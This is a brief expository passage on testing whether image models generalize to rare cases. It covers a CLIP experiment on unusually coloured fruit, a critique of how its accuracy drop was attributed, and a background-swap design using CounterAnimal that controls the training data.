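ORIC helps developers find out whether a model will fail on rare cases. This requires unusual images, though a few like them may have occurred in training. A researcher testing whether a model can generalize would instead need images that are new to it.

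A test of fruit in unusual colours illustrates the difference. Gare and colleagues searched the web for all 333 combinations of nine colours and 37 kinds of fruit and vegetable, such as "purple lemon". A CLIP model's accuracy was 81.0% on an existing set of fruit photographs and 51.3% on the new images. Some of the new images may have been in CLIP's training data, since they came from the web, but purple lemons are still rare, and the model still got many of the images wrong.

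Gare and colleagues' claim that colour explains the whole 30-point drop is too strong, because the 333 combinations include ordinary ones, such as yellow lemons, and some images are drawings. Comparing yellow and purple lemons from the same web search would isolate the effect of colour.

A model can score high on unusual images because it generalized or because it was trained on similar ones. To tell which, researchers need control over at least part of the training data. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) gets this control by adding its own training stage using CounterAnimal. It pairs similar animals, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trains a classifier on photographs in which each animal appears on only one kind of background, for example ptarmigans on snow and prairie chickens on grass. The test then includes photographs with the backgrounds swapped. The shift between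 this last training stage and the test is therefore known exactly, although the pretrained model may have been trained on many photographs of ptarmigans on grass.
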